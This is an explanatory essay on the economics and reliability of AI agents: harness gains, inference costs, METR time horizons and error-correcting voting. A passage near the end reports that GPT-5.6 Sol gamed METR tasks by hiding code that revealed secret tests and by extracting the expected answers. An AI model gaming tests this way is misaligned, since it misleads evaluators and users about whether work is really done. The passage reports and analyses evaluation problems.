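GPT-5.5 is one of the best examples for people who expect further gains. It scored 0.4% in ARC Prize's official test, but 41.2% on the public games with PRO-LONG. When only the best of five runs on each game counted, it scored 60.1%, so it could sometimes solve games that it usually failed. RL is good at turning occasional successes into reliable ones. Developers have put much of their effort into coding agents, so there may be more to gain in fields that have had less attention.

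Sceptics reply that RL has already brought out most of the easily reached ability, at least on the kinds of task that developers train on. They accept that a company could get more from a model by spending as much on inference as it would pay a person, or even more. But they expect the result only to match what ordinary use of new models will offer 6 to 12 months later, at a price few would pay. The estimate of 6 to 12 months is an informed guess from 2025, when GPT-5 was new.

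The ARC-AGI-3 results fit the idea of a short lead. Astra passed the score PRO-LONG achieved with GPT-5.5 about two months after Fox and colleagues published it, although the two tests used different games. However, the sceptics' estimate is about spending more on inference, so it is little help in predicting the gains from better harnesses, which can cost less. At high effort, the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score from 54.8% to 99.9% and cut the cost by more than half.

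The reserve seems to be largest where a harness doesn't give the model something it needs, as with the Standard harness. It looks smaller where agents already have reasonable tools. On OSWorld 2.0, sending several actions at once added 2 to 4 points, while replacing Claude Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 added at least 10. Someone may still build a much better harness for office work, but most of the measured progress there has come with new models.

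### Can a harness let models learn on the job?

A model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so it doesn't improve with practice the way a new employee can over six months. It loses whatever it finds out during a job unless the harness saves it.

One view is that better memory will remove this constraint. An agent could record its work and its mistakes, then search that record for similar cases. The NetHack results support this view, since the log almost doubled GPT-5.6's score within five games without any change to the model. Models also don't need to remember everything at once, because they can search a very long record for the few lines that matter. Training future models to use such records should also make them better at deciding what to save.

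The opposing view is that a record of past work isn't the same as a skill. People who have learned to drive don't consult notes about their lessons, and many experts can't fully explain how they spot a problem. A model with fixed parameters has to find and reread its notes every time, and it may fail to retrieve a relevant old case. If the most valuable part of experience is hard to put into words, models will need a way to update their parameters as they work.

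That would be harder than building a better log. Training a model on a narrow stream of new experience can damage its existing knowledge, and could reinforce mistakes it makes on the job. A developer would also need a separate version for each customer whose private information the model had learned. Periodic retraining on records from many workplaces avoids some of these problems, but the updates would be months apart, and the model wouldn't learn the details of any one job.

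The existing tests are too short to decide between the two views. Snorkel AI also lists Continual Learning Bench, which measures how much agents improve over a series of related tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lead with scores slightly below +0.2, so these agents improve somewhat as they go. It is hard to tell from these scores whether an agent would still be improving after six months in the same job, as a person often is.

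## What does extended reasoning cost, and how fast is the cost falling?

Longer chains of thought, repeated attempts and agents that read files and test output all use extra tokens, so whether people can use these methods outside a benchmark depends on their price. If someone can recognise a correct result, the average cost of getting one is

$$\text{cost per success} = \text{tokens per attempt} \times \text{price per token} \times \text{attempts per success}$$

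If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, one success takes 1/*p* attempts on average. A small model that costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time costs $2 per success. A larger model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time costs $1.25 per success. If a person paid $60 an hour must spend five minutes checking each attempt, the totals rise to $102 for the small model and $7.50 for the large one.

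### Why bills rise while token prices fall

The price per token for a given level of model quality has fallen quickly. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites a Stanford estimate that using a model as good as GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024.

But models now use far more tokens. In August 2025, Mint's *Cutting-edge AI was supposed to get cheaper. It’s more expensive than ever* gave rough figures of 50 to 500 tokens for a simple chatbot question and 100,000 to over a million for a multi-step agent task. At $10 per million tokens, a 500-token answer costs half a cent. If the price falls to $1 per million, a million-token agent task costs $1, or 200 times as much as that answer.

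A new version of a model can also cost more per task despite a price cut. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut one of its charges by 75% with Claude Fable 5.1. The new model cost $3.69 per task on a standard set of benchmarks, compared with $3.14 for Fable 5, because spending on reasoning and answers rose.

Agents have an additional cost. The harness normally sends the whole history back to the model at every turn, so the model reads the early parts of a job again and again. If each turn adds *m* tokens to the history, then over *k* turns the model reads

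$$m(1 + 2 + \dots + k) = \frac{m\,k(k+1)}{2}$$

tokens. With 1,000 tokens per turn, a job of 20 turns takes 210,000 input tokens and a job of 200 turns takes about 20 million. *The Harness Effect* (2026), which analyses the cost of business agents, notes that agents in commercial use read about 100 tokens for every one they write.

Providers make this affordable with a cache, which stores the work the model has already done on earlier text. They typically charge about a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding agents at the list prices of Kimi K3, an open model. At the lowest reasoning effort, the shares were:

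| | Share of tokens | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 6.6% | 19.6% |
| Cached input | 89.9% | 26.8% |
| Output | 3.6% | 53.6% |

Output, which includes the chain of thought, makes up less than 4% of the tokens but more than half of the cost, so longer reasoning is still expensive even when an agent uses most of its tokens for reading. Without the discount for cached text, the same work would cost about 3.4 times as much.

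The choice of model can affect cost even more. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about data, a task cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and at most $0.055 with a GLM model, at October 2026 prices. Context compaction raised the cost per task by 20% to 80%, depending on the group of models. Compaction replaces the history with a shorter summary, but the model has to write that summary, which is not yet in the cache.

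### Why inference costs recur

A developer that spends $1 billion on training a model and sells 10 billion tasks can recover the money by charging 10 cents extra per task. With 100 billion tasks, 1 cent is enough. If each task also needs $1 of inference, that cost stays at $1 per task however many tasks the developer sells.

RL adds to inference costs as well as training costs, because much of its benefit comes from longer chains of thought. Epoch AI accepts this part of Ord's argument, and adds that the harder tasks RL makes possible often need more steps anyway, so they have a large inference cost.

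### What an hour of an agent's work costs

METR's time horizons have grown exponentially, but its headline figures describe the best performance a model can reach regardless of cost. If the cost of a task grows faster than its length, agents become less competitive with people even as they take on longer work. To find out whether this is happening, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* calculates an "hourly cost", which is the cost of running a model on a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the time the task takes a skilled person. If running a model costs $20 on a task that takes a skilled person two hours, its hourly cost is $10, even if the model finishes in ten minutes.

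METR couldn't simply give Ord a cost for each model, because it runs agents until their performance stops improving and sometimes spends many times more than necessary. Ord instead used a chart of the time horizon each model reaches against the money spent on each task, which METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. Both scales are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1.

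For each model, Ord found the lowest such line that touches its curve. He called the point where they touch the sweet spot, because the model's work is cheapest per hour there. Doubling the spending more than doubles the length of task the model can do before this point, and less than doubles it after. He also marked a saturation point, where spending 10% more adds only about 1% to the task length.

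| Worker | Point on the curve | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Tasks of about 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Tasks of 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Tasks of 1.5 hours, its full horizon | $350 |
| Human software engineer | Cheapest rate | $120 |

By these figures, GPT-5 cost about $10 on a 45-minute task, compared with $90 for an engineer. On a two-hour task both cost $240, and GPT-5 failed about half the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, practical use of agents will fall further and further behind METR's trend.

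Ord acknowledges that the data are weak. He had only a few models, read the values off a chart and did not plot hourly cost against release date. METR's prices for OpenAI's reasoning models seem to have been estimates based on o1, and Ord suspects that they were several times too high. In a later METR chart measured in tokens instead of dollars, those models are closer to the others, which supports his suspicion. This is a serious problem for the comparison with human wages, because the highest costs in the table are all for OpenAI's models.

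Some agents also wait until their budget has almost run out to answer. Their curves stay flat and then jump at the end, so they look worse at low spending than they are. More generally, the chart shows what an agent had achieved when METR cut it off at each level of spending. An agent that knew it had only $5 might plan its work differently and get more done.

### Longer tasks or more spending on the same task?

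A rising cost per task is a problem only if it takes up a growing share of what a person would charge. In a simple picture, the length of task a model can do first grows in proportion to spending, as it does for people. Past some point the returns flatten, and each further increase in length takes a much larger increase in spending. A better model can extend the proportional stretch, or it can make better use of money in the flat part. The table gives an invented example of each, with the length of task that a model can do at four levels of spending:

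| Spending per task | Old model | New model with a longer proportional stretch | New model with better returns at high spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| $4 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| $16 | 1.5 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| $64 | 2 hours | 6 hours | 4 hours |

Suppose a person charges $100 an hour. Both new models can do four-hour tasks, which the old one can't do even with $64. The new model whose cost stays proportional to task length for longer does them for $16. That is 4% of the human price, the same share the old model needed for one-hour tasks. Developers could repeat this kind of progress many times without making agents uncompetitive.

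Using the other model costs $64, or 16% of the human price. If each further doubling of task length also quadrupled the spending, a 32-hour task would cost $4,096, while a person would charge $3,200. When people call inference scaling a one-time gain, they are usually worried about this kind of progress.

METR's curves roughly match this picture, except that they start out steeper than proportional. Ord found that even the lowest hourly rates were higher for models with longer horizons, which suggests that newer models did more than extend the cheap stretch. But the correlation was weak and depends partly on the doubtful OpenAI prices. On METR's chart, o1 did better than o3 and GPT-5 at small token budgets, so extra RL doesn't always make a model more efficient on short tasks. A better measure would be each model's best performance at a fixed share of human cost, which METR's chart wasn't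 designed to show.

### How quickly do existing abilities get cheaper?

Every model in Ord's analysis was among the best available when it came out. Epoch AI objects that this leaves out how later models reach the same level for less money.

In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 reached that score with about 5 million, less than an eighth as many. Each token cost more, so Epoch estimates that the cost of reaching the score fell by a factor of roughly three. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to a fall of 3^(12/8), or about 5.2 times, in a year. Overall, Epoch estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year.

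Developers can lower the cost of extended reasoning by distilling large models into small ones and by training models to reach an answer in fewer steps. Better software also gets more tokens from the same chips, and newer chips do more computation per dollar.

Epoch gives the example of an AI that can perfectly copy the web interface for a complex economic model, at an initial cost of $50,000.

| | Cost falls 10 times a year | Cost falls 5 times a year |
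|---|---|---|
| At first | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| After one year | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| After two years | $500 | $2,000 |

If a person would charge $5,000 for the job, the AI matches that price after 12 months at the faster rate and after about 17 months at the slower one. In general, if an ability first costs *r* times as much as a person and its cost falls by a factor of *f* each year, it becomes competitive after

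$$t = \frac{\ln r}{\ln f} \text{ years}$$

Ord's worry and Epoch's reply are therefore compatible. If new abilities appear at ever higher multiples of human cost, the delay before people can afford them grows, but slowly. With costs falling fivefold a year, doubling the initial price adds only about five months.

Epoch itself questions how long such rapid falls can last. There may be a minimum size below which a model can't be a good general agent. Distilled models also tend to be more brittle, and they do better on benchmarks than on other work, so part of the measured fall may not carry over.

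In a larger analysis for Epoch, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report an even faster decline, with the cost of reaching a given score falling about 13-fold a year since 2023. They looked for the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, counting the tokens each model used and their price. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 needed about $0.30 per question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna needed $0.0004. If costs fell 13-fold a year, the $50,000 job would cost about $300 after two years.

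The cost of an ability falls fastest when the ability is new. When a model first reaches a score, the cost of matching it falls by 66% a quarter, or a factor of about 75 a year. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter, or a factor of 4.7 a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for something no competitor offers, until competition removes the premium. If that is right, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins and can happen only once for each ability.

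Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* describes other limits of the research. Developers may have trained their models for these particular tests, and real users don't switch to the cheapest model every time a new one appears. The five benchmarks also consist of questions and puzzles, so they can't show how fast the cost of a full day of agent work is falling.

### Cheaper at each level, more expensive at the frontier

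Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured both trends with the same data. They combined Epoch's records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted the equation

$$\log(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(\text{score}) + \beta_2\,t$$

in which the price is the cost of running the whole benchmark, *t* is time in years, and the logit, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), stretches out scores *s* near 0 and 100%. The coefficient *β*₂ measures how fast the price changes when the score stays the same. With natural logarithms, a value of −1.67 means that the price falls by a factor of *e*^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

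The main results cover only models that offered a better score or a lower price than anything before them:

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% confidence interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

Of the three benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of the SWE-bench software problems, most resembles an agent's work. Its result is also by far the least certain, and the data don't rule out a factor below 1, which would mean that the price had risen. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the price about threefold each year, after allowing for cheaper chips and shrinking profit margins.

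Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record grew by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. The two trends can coexist because record scores take much more inference. If the price of inference falls to a tenth but a new record takes 100 times as much inference, that record costs ten times as much as the old one.

Gundlach and colleagues then estimated how fast scores would have risen if cost had stayed constant. On GPQA Diamond, holding cost fixed cut the yearly improvement roughly in half among the models that offered the best value. The effect was much smaller on the other two benchmarks, and it disappeared on GPQA Diamond when the sample included only the seven record-setting models. Rising spending therefore explains a good part of the progress on one science test, but these data don't show that it explains most progress in general.

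Buyers who pay list prices may see a much smaller fall than these estimates suggest. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index from 21,024 posted prices across the market, adjusted for model capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a fixed level of capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average posted price rose slightly, and the whole decline came from new models that were more capable than older ones at a similar price. The index didn't fall between January and July 2026.

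Zhu's rate is slower than Epoch's largely because Epoch tracks the cheapest model that can reach a given score at any time, whereas Zhu's index covers cheap and expensive models alike. Zhu's estimate also depends on which benchmarks are used to measure capability. When Zhu left out six that may have leaked into training data, the estimated price decline slowed to about 29% a year, and the interval around that estimate included a price increase.

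The price per token doesn't reflect how many tokens a task needs. In the first version of a study, from August 2026, Zhu reported a result for the price per completed task, but withdrew it in the November revision because the data couldn't support it. The three revised estimates are rises of about 36% and 120% a year and a fall of about 38%, and each estimate's interval includes both rises and falls. The main problem is that the token counts came from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. Zhu also had prices for only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's list of cheapest options, so the study doesn't contradict Epoch's estimate.

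### When does a high price matter?

For routine work, an agent's cost should usually be compared with wages. A company that needs its accounts done every month has to pay for them every month, because last month's answer is of little use. An agent that costs more than an accountant and makes more mistakes isn't worth using for this, whatever it scores on a benchmark. A more expensive agent can be worth using when speed is valuable. If an online shop loses $10,000 for every hour it is offline, it is worth paying an agent $500 to fix the fault an hour sooner.

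A high price matters much less when people need a result only once. In September 2026, attempts on Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős problems cost $220,000 in total. Few people would pay that for help with a calculation, but once someone has a correct proof, every mathematician can use it for free. The cost of finding a proof is then like the cost of training a model, because one payment serves everyone.

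The cost of a solution should include the failed attempts, because nobody knows beforehand which problems a model can solve. If $220,000 of attempts produces one proof, that proof cost $220,000, even if the successful attempt used only $500 of tokens. If it produces ten, they cost $22,000 each on average. Whether that is worth paying depends on how important the problems are and how long mathematicians would otherwise have spent on them.

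Developers can also reuse expensive reasoning by training a smaller model on a large model's successful chains of thought. The cost of generating those chains is then part of the cost of making the smaller model.

Very expensive demonstrations are therefore useful for forecasting what will later become affordable, with longer delays for higher prices. Gundlach and colleagues cite OpenAI's test of o3 on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the most expensive setting cost about $3,000 per task. If a person would solve such a puzzle for $5, the model cost 600 times as much. Its cost would take about four years to reach $5 if it fell fivefold each year, or about two and a half years if it fell thirteenfold.

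### Chips, memory and power

When tokens get cheaper, people use more of them. Tom's Hardware reported in September 2026 that token use had grown more than 25-fold in a year. If there isn't enough hardware to produce those tokens, providers have to raise prices or limit how much each customer can use.

Chips need memory as well as raw computing speed for this work. To produce each token, they must read the model's parameters from memory, along with stored results for the text in the context. Suppose a server has 1,000 gigabytes of fast memory and the model takes up 600. If each agent's context needs 10 gigabytes, the server can run 40 agents at once. If the contexts double in length, it can run only 20, even if the processors have time to spare. Long-running agents therefore place especially heavy demands on memory, and compaction can reduce the hardware needed even where it doesn't lower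 the customer's bill.

Hardware capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its findings to early December 2026. Epoch AI now accounts for memory and the connections between chips when it measures this capacity. Computing speed alone grew 2.6-fold. Neither rate is directly comparable with the growth in token use, because a small model needs far less hardware per token than a large one. But if capacity grew 4.6-fold while the hardware needed for each task rose tenfold, providers could serve fewer than half as many tasks as before.

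The supply of AI compute is still expanding quickly. Broadcom makes TPUs, AI chips designed by Google, and the computing power of its shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In August, Epoch AI cited Anthropic's expansion to argue that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the first limit on compute growth at leading companies. In October, it calculated that planned construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, though the estimate depends heavily on how much compute each agent uses.

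Electricity is a limit mainly because it takes a long time to secure. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Doubling the operating costs would add less than 3% of the initial investment each year, so the owner can afford expensive power. But new power stations and grid connections can take years to build, and chips can't produce tokens until they have electricity.

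## Why do agents fail on long tasks, and are they becoming more reliable?

Cheaper tokens make longer runs affordable, but a longer run also gives an agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose a job has *n* steps, the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the whole job. The agent then completes the job with probability *p*^*n*. Setting this equal to one half gives the number of steps the agent can complete half of the time:

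$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

| Success rate per step | Steps completed half of the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

### Small gains per step, large gains in length

A model that scores 99.9% on a test of single steps can do jobs ten times as long as one that scores 99%, though the two scores look almost the same. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short benchmarks can therefore make progress look slower than it is. A model at 99% has to reach about 99.5% to double the length of job it can do, and 99.75% to double it again, so job length grows exponentially even as the gains in accuracy shrink.

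The formula doesn't predict that this will continue. Each doubling requires developers to remove half of the remaining errors, which may get harder each time.

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether models make such errors when they know exactly what to do. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge.

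The first models tested had between 4 and 32 billion parameters and answered without reasoning. All but the two smallest almost always got the first turn right. But even the best made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, which is what a success rate of about 95% per turn would produce. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though their extra knowledge was no help with the task.

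Accuracy also fell as a run went on, which the simple formula doesn't allow for. The cause could have been the growing length of the conversation or the wrong answers accumulating in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones they made. One likely reason is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text's existing pattern, and a text full of wrong sums probably continues with another.

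Reasoning models largely avoided this problem. The reasoning versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. RL may have helped, since it rewards a model for getting the task right rather than producing a likely continuation. The setup also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked out each turn afresh. Removing old turns helped ordinary models too, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

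Keeping the model's earlier reasoning helped a great deal on ARC-AGI-3, which seems to conflict with this finding, but the two tasks need different things from the history. A model playing a game needs to remember what it has worked out about the rules. When it is adding up numbers, it needs only the last total, and a harness that keeps the whole history also keeps any mistakes in it.

In a final experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave the models many words at once and measured the most words each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even very large models managed no more than six. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If the steps were independent, these results would correspond to a success rate per step of 99.81% for Gemini and 99.99% for GPT-5, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points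 would explain an 18-fold difference in length.

These models date from 2025, and adding numbers is much simpler than most agents' work. A model can also split a long sum into groups, so the words aren't really separate steps. The scoring gave no credit for noticing and correcting a mistake, which is a large part of how people complete long tasks.

### Does an agent have a half-life?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord applied the same idea to METR's results, with human working time in place of steps. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in every minute of work that a person would need, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

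$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T}$$

where *T* is the agent's 50% time horizon. *T* works like the half-life of a radioactive material. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Under the formula, the 80% horizon is 0.32*T*, the 90% horizon is 0.15*T* and the 99% horizon is 0.0145*T*. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours could therefore do tasks of only about nine minutes with 99% reliability. To raise its 99% horizon to ten hours, *T* would have to double about six times. That would take between three and four years if horizons double every seven months, and about two years if they double every four.

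When Ord wrote this, the formula fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had an 80% horizon that was a quarter of its 50% horizon, which is close to the formula's 0.32 given the noise in the data. The formula fits later models much less well. The table uses METR's original set of tasks, and its figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the forum LessWrong.

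| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 53 minutes | 32 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Ord's formula | | | 0.32 |

For Claude Opus 4.5, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the measured 27 minutes. It also predicts a 94% success rate on 27-minute tasks, where METR's curve gives 80%. Opus 4.5 fails more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than the formula predicts.

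One possible reason is that two tasks of the same length can differ a lot in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on every task, but its half-life is 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half:

| Task length | Harder half | Easier half | Average | Ord's formula with the same 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 71% | 99% | 85% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 25% | 96% | 60% | 69% |
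| 4 hours | 0.4% | 84% | 42% | 22% |
| 16 hours | 0% | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |

This agent's 50% horizon is 1 hour 51 minutes and its 80% horizon is 21 minutes, a ratio of 0.19. Hard tasks lower its average success rate even when they are short. Nearly all the long tasks it completes are easy ones, so the average falls slowly as tasks get longer. Anyone looking only at the average would think the agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, although its failure rate stays constant throughout each task.

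Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), he later concluded that failure rates probably do decline as a task goes on. Zhao shows that METR's curves can't support that conclusion, because constant or even rising failure rates could produce the same curves if tasks vary enough in difficulty.

Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. If the failure rate is constant within each task, succeeding twice in a row on a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once on a two-hour task (49% in the example). In METR's original data, the five best models did better than that. For the median model, two successes in a row were about as likely as one success on a task only 1.3 times as long.

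Zhao takes this as evidence that the risk of failure rises during a task, as it would if mistakes led to more mistakes. It could also mean that, as tasks get longer, their difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. The result depends on several assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and in METR's newer data it disappears for every leading model when Zhao uses only tasks that people were actually timed on. Giving agents the same task at several lengths would be a much better test. There is currently no good evidence that an agent's risk of failure falls during a task.

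### How METR measures time horizons

METR's original suite had 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. METR timed people with relevant experience on many of them and estimated the times for others. To get a horizon from a model's results, it fits a curve to the share of successes:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × 4^(−1/*β*), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when *β* = 1. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is 0.09 times its 50% horizon, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.6.

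The same two numbers determine the whole curve, so the 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement. As METR (2026) points out, a model that improves on hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. Suppose a new model solves a few more ten-hour tasks than its predecessor and does equally well on short ones. The best-fitting curve is then flatter, which lowers it for short tasks even though the model has got no worse at them. Part of the gap between Opus 4.5 and Ord's formula may come from this.

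Estimates of time horizons at very high reliability depend even more on the choice of curve. For Opus 4.5, Ord's formula gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while METR's curve gives about seven seconds, though METR doesn't report a 99% horizon.

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11% because the tasks had changed. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, while the estimate for the period since 2019 was closer to seven months. In March, METR corrected a modelling error, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

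| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 3 hours 57 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours 34 minutes | 55 minutes |
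| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6 hours 30 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |

The table mixes values from before and after the March correction, so small differences between models mean little. The overall rise is far too large to have come from the correction.

### Running out of long tasks

To find the task length at which a model fails half of the time, METR needs many tasks that the model can't do, and by early 2026 it had few left. Its 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its enlarged task suite as "nearly saturated".

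*How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models of its time, so solving one or two more made a large difference to a model's headline figure. Many of these were cybersecurity exercises or machine-learning tasks, which developers train for anyway. The times recorded for humans are also uncertain. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people.

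METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and could say only that its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that just 5 of the 228 tasks take a person that long.

GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem in June 2026. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the 50% horizons that result from three ways of scoring these attempts:

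| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as a failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as a success | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure underestimates Sol if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while leaving the attempts out overestimates it if it cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't solve. Because the suite has so few long tasks, a few of these scoring decisions can change the result by a factor of 20. Someone who wants to give Sol a long job should probably look at the lowest figure, because they would also count work that only appears finished as a failure.

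METR has since relied more on other kinds of test. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 with five tasks, including a budget version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the horizon chart. The update includes tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

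The update found that some abilities are still growing exponentially but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Horizons also seem much shorter on developers' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a 46% success rate on its two-to-four-hour research tasks, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that reliability on such tasks is rising far more slowly than METR's chart implies.

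### What can stop errors from compounding?

The formula at the start of the section assumes that one mistake ruins the job. But an agent that notices a mistake can fix it, so its success depends on how many errors go unnoticed. The table shows how different safeguards would affect an agent that gets 99% of steps right, if its errors are independent.

| Safeguard at each step | Errors that remain | Steps completed half of the time |
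|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 69 |
| A check finds 90% of errors and the agent retries | 1 in 1,000 | 690 |
| The agent takes the majority of three answers | 1 in 3,400 | 2,300 |
| The agent takes the first answer to get three votes | 1 in 100,000 | 70,000 |

The check adds by far the least work if someone already has one, since the agent repeats only about one step in a hundred. Voting needs no outside check, but it means running every step at least two or three times.

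*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) tested voting on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The reasoning models in Apple's experiment almost never solved the puzzle with ten. The paper's system, MAKER, gave each move to a separate agent, decided on it by a vote among several answers, and completed the puzzle without an error. Three answers were enough for most moves, and the number of undecided moves then fell exponentially with each further round.

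The result fits the arithmetic well. If a model gets 99.9% of single moves right and its errors are independent, the first answer to get three votes will be wrong about once in 100 million moves. The system would then make a million moves without an error about 99% of the time.

Real errors are not fully independent. If the model usually gives the same wrong answer at one step in a thousand, voting selects that answer, and the agent can't get much past 690 steps however many votes it takes. A few moves in the million-step run needed far more rounds of voting than the rest. MAKER limits this problem by discarding answers that show signs of confused reasoning, which Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging.

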